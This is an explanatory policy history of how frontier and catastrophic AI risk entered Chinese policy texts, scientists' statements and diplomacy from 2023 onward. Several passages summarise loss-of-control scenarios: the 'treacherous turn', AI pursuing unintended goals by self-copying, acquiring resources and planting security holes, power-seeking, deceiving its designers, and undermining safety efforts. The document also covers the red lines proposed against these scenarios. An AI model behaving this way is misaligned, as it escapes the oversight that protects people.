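# How frontier and catastrophic AI risk entered Chinese policy discourse, 2023 to 2025

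## What "AI safety" meant in Chinese policy before October 2023

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some scientists fear that these models could cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, either because people misuse them or because people become unable to direct, correct or stop them. Specialists call the second danger "loss of control". The term "catastrophic risk" covers both.

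Chinese technical experts have worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Government policy dealt mainly with online content, data and economic growth. That began to change between October 2023 and February 2025. Scientists included catastrophic risk in joint statements, a standards body in a risk framework, and AI companies in pledges. Party leaders also called for AI safety oversight, but didn't say which risks they meant.

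### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It means security in the 2017 rules on new technology in online news (*互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. In an *anquan* assessment under these rules, officials grade a technology by its power to sway public opinion, its capacity to mobilise people and the resulting content risks. In a 2021 paper, seven Chinese researchers used the same word for the danger that a machine might outgrow human control. This is "safety" in the sense of the Western debate, although their English abstract uses the phrase "security risks".

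Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they choose differently. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, printed its own English title on the cover of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). Georgetown University translated the title of the same document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

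The State Council, China's cabinet, promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in its 2017 development plan, as translated in MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, and Xi Jinping used almost the same words in a 2018 speech. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged from the context that Party leaders had national security and sovereign control over AI in mind, rather than the technical safety of the systems. On this reading, "controllable" refers to the Chinese state's control over the technology, even though the phrase resembles the language of the Western AI safety debate.

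Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the term has since begun to reflect international concern about extreme risks. The research group China Media Project urged caution about that inference in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The dispute is hard to settle without a list of the dangers the term covers, and many Chinese policy texts don't give one.

### Who writes the texts, and what force they have

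Xi and the Party's Central Committee set the direction. Xi seems to have left the detail of AI rules to others. Sheehan (2023) notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that state media had not described him as directing the regulations, and many provisions go back to think tanks and academics. The State Council, which ranks next, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law for the legislature.

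The CAC has done most of the drafting. It gets the Central Committee's approval to regulate an issue, writes the draft with help from other ministries' experts, and collects those ministries' signatures on the final text. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regularly co-signs, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has worked closely with the CAC. Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved on to matters such as frontier AI research, because the agency exists to control online content.

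The texts this system produces differ widely in force. A Party decision carries the most political authority. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, counts the resolutions of Central Committee plenums among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. (Ng works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that documents AI safety in China and also takes part in it.) But companies have nothing to comply with until a ministry turns a Party decision into rules. Binding regulations create duties, and regulators can punish a breach. Voluntary standards create no legal duty but can matter a good deal in practice, since companies that assess their own models for the CAC largely follow the TC260 document.

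Diplomatic statements and pledges constrain developers less. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, for example, presented China's principles to other governments but placed no obligations on Chinese developers. A pledge binds only the people or companies that sign it, and mostly through their reputation.

### The content rules of 2021 to 2023

China's first binding AI rules grew out of the Party's fear of losing control over the news. ByteDance's app Toutiao used an algorithm to choose each reader's stories, and in 2017 the Party turned against the company. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the later rules on recommendation algorithms to the threat that personalized news posed to the Party's single narrative, and the rules on deepfakes to the popularity of face-swap videos.

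The CAC and three other agencies issued the rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021. The rules require platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to manually adjust their lists of hot topics to match government priorities. The deepfake rules followed in November 2022 under the name "deep synthesis", a blander term that the technology company Tencent had brought into use. They require providers to label synthetic material that could mislead the public, register users under their real names and keep to "the correct political direction". Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon began work on a third regulation, aimed at text generators.

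Some clauses go beyond content security, the aim of keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of online and AI-generated content. For example, the algorithm rules also protect delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and they forbid excessive price discrimination. But the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) do not cover catastrophic risks. Article 4 forbids outputs such as incitement to subversion or separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and fake information. It also forbids advocacy of terrorism but does not list help with building a weapon, and none of the 24 articles deals with a system that its operators cannot stop.

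### Filing and testing before release

Article 17 of the measures applies to generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The filing system, known in English as the algorithm registry, dates from the 2021 rules. Developers submit information about their training data and a report assessing their own *anquan*. That report could be anything from cursory to comprehensive, and the state does not appear to gain access to the code (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

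The CAC added a tougher procedure for large models. According to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office of the CAC passes each application to the national office, which publishes a filing number for each approved service. The newsletter ChinaTalk found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that ordinary registration is largely a formality, whereas the authorities test large models directly over several rounds.

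Two leading scholars quoted by ChinaTalk disagree about whether this process is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang says lawyers have observed that many firms now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan holds that regulators began to treat registration more like a licensing regime. If the accounts of repeated testing are right, Sheehan's description fits better, at least for the big public chatbots. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly "received approval" to offer their services to the public.

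Ng points out that if regulators came to worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, they could simply tell developers to cover that risk in the self-assessment, but that so far they have focused on social stability and data security. TC260's 2024 document gave the assessments more definite criteria, and SAMR followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025).

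The July 2023 measures were also much gentler than the CAC's April draft. Sun and Zeng compare the two in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The draft required providers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on material from across the internet. The final text requires only that they take effective measures to improve these qualities. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat illegal content. You Chuanman, who directs a regulation research centre in Shenzhen, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that such a deadline "could be a daunting challenge". The final text dropped the deadline and the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, although Article 21 still refers to penalties under other laws.

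They were replaced by articles that encourage innovation, home-grown chips and shared computing resources, and by a principle of equal emphasis on "development and security". Six more agencies signed, including MIIT and the state's economic planners. Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from legal experts and from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. Singer and colleagues also cite the economy, since the Party wanted growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

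Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This makes sense for a rule about what the public reads, but it leaves out some catastrophic risks. The measures do not cover a developer losing control of a model before release, or someone misusing it inside a laboratory.

### Early warnings about loss of control

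Meanwhile a few scientists were writing about *anquan* in its other sense. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered the risks of a single system that could handle every kind of intelligent task. They argued that people can control the first version, but that the system might then design the rules of its own development, improve itself faster with every round and pass beyond human understanding. A machine that obeys while it is weak may stop obeying once it is stronger than people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "treacherous turn", so developers cannot infer from tests on an early version how reliable a later one will be. If an intelligence explosion came, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" (Sheehan's translation).

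The proposed remedies were explicit limits on each action the system can take, outside monitoring that can interrupt it, and attempts to give it harmless motives and human values. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the difficulties. For instance, they thought it unlikely that anyone could write rules detailed enough for every situation and get them right the first time.

Much of this comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Sheehan does not find it especially novel. The paper drew attention because of its last-named author, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory. Gao sits on high-level government advisory bodies and is the only scientist who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Still, the paper is weak evidence of official alarm. The Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for it under a project on AI *anquan*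 and "independent control" (自主可控), a stock phrase for technology that does not depend on foreigners. Liu and colleagues also complained that Chinese researchers and companies concentrated on developing AI and seldom considered the safety of general AI.

The idea of human control entered an official text in September 2021, when an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) includes the instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and a right to shut an AI system down at any time. Sheehan reads this as the first hint that concern about frontier AI was entering policy discourse. But the instruction closes an item that begins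 with people's right to accept or refuse AI services and to withdraw from them, so concern for consumer choice explains it about as well as fear of losing control of AI. The committee set no penalties and no means of enforcement. An almost identical line appears in Xi's initiative of October 2023.

### ChatGPT and the scientists

Catastrophic AI risk became a more public topic after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a par with work against pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included leading Chinese academics and industry figures, among them Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement required little of its signatories and committed no ministry to anything, but the danger it described was clearly distinct from content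 security.

The next month the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety, where prominent Chinese computer scientists spoke with Western colleagues. The academy's dean and a former president of Baidu were among those who publicly voiced concern in the first half of 2023.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, had touched on AI safety in talks since about 2020 and was now raising it more often and more urgently. Two other people at Tsinghua would matter in the following years. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy and an adviser to the State Council, chaired the committee that wrote the Ethical Norms. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs the university's centre for international security and had led work on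 a set of AI principles in 2019. Zeng, who signed the extinction statement, studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and sits on a national committee for AI governance.

None of the four is known as a company head, which is an advantage when advising on policy in China. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them while developing policy. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American technology executives to steer public debate. Singer and colleagues add that professors often advise senior leaders, and that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals.

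For example, academics and journalists documented delivery workers' dangerous conditions, the public was outraged, and officials added protections to the algorithm rules. Tencent's vocabulary and the softened measures of July 2023 suggest that companies have influence too, but they used it to shape rules that were already on the way. The scientists wanted the state to address a danger that had not yet hurt anyone and that no Chinese regulation covered in the summer of 2023.

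## October 2023 to early July 2024: human control, red lines and international summits

Chinese diplomats raised catastrophic AI risk before Chinese regulators did. In July 2023, the month China issued its generative AI measures, its ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that the world had to keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At a Security Council briefing the same month, Zeng Yi warned that AI might cause human extinction. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to collect the most encouraging quotations. In October 2023, Xi himself endorsed human control of AI, in much vaguer terms.

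### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips the day before, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) points out. The new controls can't have prompted the initiative, because a day is too short to draft one. But they updated restrictions that were already a year old, and the initiative contains a good deal about such restrictions.

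The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) mentions human control once, in the fifth of its eleven proposals, and never describes how people might lose control of AI. The fifth proposal calls on AI developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. It also recommends a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels", with different management for different tiers, but does not define the levels, give an example of a high-risk system or name anyone to do the testing. The third proposal covers misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals, but does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

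Much more of the text concerns relations between states. The initiative calls on countries that supply AI products abroad to respect the buyers' sovereignty and laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and the disruption of supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", a fairly clear reference to the American chip controls. It calls for developing countries to have a larger voice, and for the UN to host discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

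GAIGI's line on human control closely follows the Ethical Norms that a ministry's expert committee had published in 2021. Sheehan thinks this raised the idea from one ministry's soft law to a principle that the top leadership endorses. In the 2021 text, the phrase came after people's right to refuse AI services, but in GAIGI it appears among instructions to developers about predictability and traceability. The new context brings it closer to what safety researchers mean by control, though a government worried only about political control could have written the same words.

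China sent GAIGI to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). In the first days of November, Gao Lin of the CAC told a meeting of TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, to treat it as a guiding framework for new standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. GAIGI could therefore affect developers indirectly if the committee turned its principles into standards they could apply.

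### China at Bletchley Park

Two weeks after the Belt and Road Forum, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, travelled to Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. On 1 November, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration there.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is far more specific about the danger than GAIGI. It covers frontier models and some dangerous narrow systems, and recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Such harm could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By signing, China's government committed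 itself, on paper, to a description of catastrophic risk that its own initiative lacked.

The signatories resolved only to identify shared risks, build scientific understanding of them and develop policies suited to their "national circumstances". Wu used part of the opening session to restate Xi's message. He defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop AI. In Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security took this as an allusion to the chip controls. The delegation also asked for more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

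On the second day, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a meeting for "like-minded" governments, and China was missing from the list of participants and the group photograph. The Chinese ministry said afterwards that Wu had been there. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), China did not back that day's agreement on testing AI models, and the ministry would not explain why. Britain did not explain the arrangements either, so it is unclear whether China refused the agreement or never had a real chance to join it.

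It is unclear whether China went to Bletchley because it feared AI or because it feared being left out. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about exclusion from international governance, and that signing the declaration kept them involved whether or not they shared its concerns. Drexel suggested that China might also see safety talks as a way to buy time to develop its own AI. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, the South China Morning Post reported.

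Truss's objection has little force against this text, which contains hardly anything a government could break. The worry about motives is more serious. China was evidently selective about what it signed, since it stayed out of the testing agreement a day later, but this does little to answer the worry, because a government willing to sign only undemanding texts would have done the same. A better reply is that the motives are compatible, since leaders who took catastrophic risk seriously would also want a say in the rules. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Henshall that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger without being on good terms, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear non-proliferation.

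Fear of exclusion is enough to explain why China attended the Bletchley summit, so its signing of the declaration there is weak evidence that Chinese leaders were concerned about the risks of frontier AI. Officials' actions within China are better evidence, because a place in international talks was not at stake.

### The scientists' statements

The scientists' position is clearer. On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan released a paper on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers in the West. Two other co-authors worked in China: Zhang Ya-Qin, the former president of Baidu, and Gao Qiqi, a scholar at a Shanghai university of law and politics. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

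Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, explain how people could lose control of AI. Developers train a system by rewarding it, but the reward rarely captures everything they want, and the training data never cover every situation. The system may therefore learn goals that nobody intended. If it is capable enough, it might pursue them by winning people's trust, acquiring money, copying itself across servers or planting security holes in the code it writes. People could also lose control without any scheming by the system, if companies and armies under competitive pressure hand over more and more decisions because human checking is slow and expensive. The paper lists "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" among the possible outcomes.

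They proposed measures that would have been demanding for any government. Rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do. Governments would be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development. Companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

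Drexel found the paper surprising, because the Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions, and guessed that the Chinese authors had cleared it with officials first. If that guess is right, somebody in government was at least willing to let them make the argument.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before Bletchley. Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed its statement. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories wanted independent audits of frontier developers and government monitoring of large data centres. They also proposed red lines, meaning things an AI system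 must never do or be able to do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The signatories left drawing up a list of red lines to the next meeting.

### The Beijing red lines

That meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy as co-host. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins from the view that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It contains five red lines, which the signatories described as a first list:

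- An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people have explicitly approved this and help with it. The ban extends to building new systems that are at least about as capable.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
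- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

The red line against deception helps enforce the others, because a developer can't test for a dangerous ability that the system hides. Most of the red lines forbid an ability, so a developer could breach them before any harm occurs, but the one on power seeking forbids only actions. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot of room for argument, and the signatories accepted that researchers still had to turn the red lines into usable tests.

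To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that governments immediately require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registering training runs would cover unreleased models, which China's own filing system left out. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The signatories also wanted countries to open their markets only to developers from places whose rules met a global standard, and they repeated the demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety.

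Thirteen of the 25 signatories listed by IDAIS came from China. They included Yao, Xue, Fu Ying, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and two current leaders of the Beijing Academy, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan. Yang Yaodong, who runs an AI alignment research group at Peking University, also signed. The other four came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning.

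On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum project organised the event. The account doesn't name the officials or report any promise from them. The statement did not bind any government or require any company to register a model. Still, scientists who advise the Chinese state had presented a detailed proposal to its officials at an event hosted by a Chinese state-backed institute.

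At a later dialogue in Venice in September 2024, the scientists added "early-warning thresholds" to the proposal, meaning levels of ability at which a model may be nearing a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would let developers below those thresholds do limited testing and require a safety case from developers above them. In Shanghai in July 2025, the focus moved to deception. By then the scientists could point to experiments, and they stated that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They again met senior Chinese officials.

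The 2026 meeting, in London, dealt mainly with misuse. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the other signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

### Seoul and Shanghai, May to July 2024

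In May 2024, two months after Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, his company, Zhipu, became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Leading developers made these voluntary pledges at the AI summit in Seoul, promising to put safeguards on their large models. Sheehan observed that summer that Chinese research on frontier safety came mostly from universities, and that leading Chinese AI companies published little of it compared with their American counterparts. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to the scientific report on advanced AI that Bengio presented at the Seoul summit.

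In early July 2024, speakers at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual Shanghai event backed by the central government, disagreed about how near the danger was. Gao Wen described artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle every kind of intelligent task, as a distant possibility. This is consistent with Gao's 2021 paper, which did not say that an intelligence explosion was close. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. Yao was blunter in June 2025, when, according to MIRI, he said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks.

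At the conference, Zhou's laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers published a report on AI safety as a "global public good". They wanted governments to pay for risk assessment tools and share them across borders. The theme was a shrewd choice for China because a state can give away safety tools without giving up its own capabilities, and because the idea fits GAIGI's emphasis on access for all countries.

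### What the diplomacy led to

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the most concrete use of the human-control principle so far, because it named a decision that AI must not make. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement.

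China meanwhile built on the parts of GAIGI that concerned developing countries and international institutions. At WAIC in July 2025, it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with six principles and 13 actions, according to *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025), a column for the state news agency Xinhua. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. No Western country was among them. Speakers at a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

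Xi opened the 2026 conference in person. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. In January 2026 he had used the term for future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had given human control a broader meaning that included preserving human judgement and power.

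Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a different explanation in the same forum. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, the problem is more immediate, and China also has to reassure foreign customers. If Lu is right, concern and self-interest have grown together, and an explanation should include both. Xi's speech combines them, since its paragraph on human control ends with a complaint about countries that overstretch "national security" in AI.

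Talks with the United States resumed under President Trump. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on it (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In July the two governments planned an official dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The agenda included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, military power and jobs (Asia Times, 2026). The dialogue had taken place by the time Xi visited the White House on 24 September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

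In its account of the September summit, China repeated the phrase "always under human control" and proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). Xi made the same appeal in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

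The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with advanced AI, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This goes beyond the 2024 declaration, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

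## July to September 2024: the Party's call for AI safety oversight and the first national risk framework

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the following years. The resulting Decision addressed Chinese officials, not foreign governments. The committee adopted it on 18 July and published it three days later, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision*.

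In the official English version, the leaders pledge to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", is closer to a promise of regulation. The Chinese phrase (人工智能安全监管制度) contains the ambiguous word *anquan*, which both versions translate as "safety". The leaders did not say which dangers they meant or what form the oversight should take. They gave officials until 2029 to complete all the reforms in the Decision.

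### What the clause probably covers

The AI clause appears in the Decision's long section on national security, under the heading of public security governance. It comes right after a line on cybersecurity, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological dangers. Sheehan infers from this placement, the best clue to the clause's meaning, that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. They probably did not mean AI-generated content, because the Decision covers generative AI separately.

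This is a good argument against the content reading, but it doesn't show that the leaders had frontier models in mind. A province-wide blackout caused by a faulty control system would fit the same list, as would a cyberattack by criminals using AI.

Official commentary in the following weeks did not settle the matter. An explainer that accompanied the Decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the extreme dangers in the scientists' statements. An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to the scientists' statements, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models to be safe and controllable. The explainer probably deserves more weight, since an op-ed mainly shows what the Party allows an author to argue.

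In December 2024, an essay from a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities interpreted the clause very broadly. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that also takes part in AI safety work, summarised the essay in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. The essay predicted that AI safety would be a key area of work for five years because the plenum had included it. The risks it listed included AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, social disruption, and China developing AI more slowly than other countries. It did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

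### The framework of September 2024

Seven weeks after the Decision appeared, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a much more detailed list of dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Its stated purpose is to implement GAIGI, Xi's 2023 initiative, and it does not mention the plenum. The framework created no legal duties. China Media Project called it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", for how the authorities wanted the industry to think about AI safety.

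The framework lists 26 risks. Half are "inherent" in the technology, such as unexplainable decisions, invented facts, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. This half also includes foreign export restrictions that could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The other 13 arise when people apply AI, and TC260 sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The first of the 13 is the familiar concern of content security, and a later one is the use of fake news and social media bots for "cognitive warfare".

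One application risk in the framework is that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. The entry went well beyond the 2023 generative AI measures. TC260 proposed that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training sets, and that providers remove functions open to abuse and get better at tracing what their systems are used for.

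A separate entry covers the use of AI in cyberattacks, such as cracking passwords, writing malicious code or sending phishing emails. A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures. For this risk, it lists a mechanism to stop outsiders from tampering with the model, which is an odd choice because it does little to protect the victims of an attacker who uses the model.

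The last of the 26 risks is that AI may become uncontrollable "in the future". It might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Chinese wording is a little more cautious than the official English. TC260's translators wrote "there is a risk", while China Media Project translates the same phrase as "it is not ruled out". With this entry, the framework touched on four of the five subjects of the scientists' Beijing red lines, leaving out only AI that deceives its designers or regulators.

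### How much weight loss of control received

China Media Project described the passage as a "final flourish" on a long list of more practical worries. TC260 did not rank its entries, so the countermeasures are better evidence of its priorities than the order of the list. The table's only technical measure for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls.

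Emergency controls would help if an AI system failed in a power station, but they are a poor answer to the danger described in the entry, because a system that can copy itself and acquire resources could spread beyond the sector that installed it. Like the 2023 measures, they also leave out models still in development. Other parts of the framework help somewhat, since TC260 asked developers to find reliable alignment methods and test models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and asked users in key sectors to keep AI under human control. But it did not ask anyone to test whether a model can replicate itself or resist shutdown.

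TC260 also made a potentially much stronger proposal, that the authorities register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached a certain threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. These systems would need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. The proposal resembles the registration scheme in the scientists' Beijing statement of six months earlier.

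The similarity does not prove that TC260 borrowed the idea. China already had an algorithm registry, and the committee could have arrived at a threshold by extending it. Another phrase in the same paragraph, on testing "based on AI risk levels", comes from GAIGI. TC260 also left out the threshold's value and did not mention training runs, the most demanding part of the scientists' version.

There is firmer evidence that the scientists' ideas reached security officials after the framework came out. A journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body published four expert commentaries on it. One commentary, from the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted Geoffrey Hinton and the scientists' Venice statement. A researcher from the cybersecurity body drew attention to the provisions on loss of human control. According to Concordia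 AI, experts at a state-backed standards institute expected officials to carry out the framework mainly through technical standards.

### From the plenum to the ministries

On 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier and its top official for science and technology, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must trust to accelerate with confidence on a motorway. On this view, rapid development depends on safety. Ding also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger that people neglect.

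Concordia AI took the phrase seriously because Chinese leaders seldom apply it to specific risks, and its earlier use for financial risks had been followed by concrete action. But Ding was speaking to foreigners, and a warning against unrestrained competition also suited a government facing American export controls.

In February, the revised National Emergency Response Plan, which replaced a 2005 version, listed AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, Xi led a Politburo study session on building a safer China. The session placed AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, and food and drug safety, and called for preventing harm. Both texts support Sheehan's reading of the plenum clause, although the Politburo may have just repeated the plenum's list. Neither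 made clear what an AI emergency would look like.

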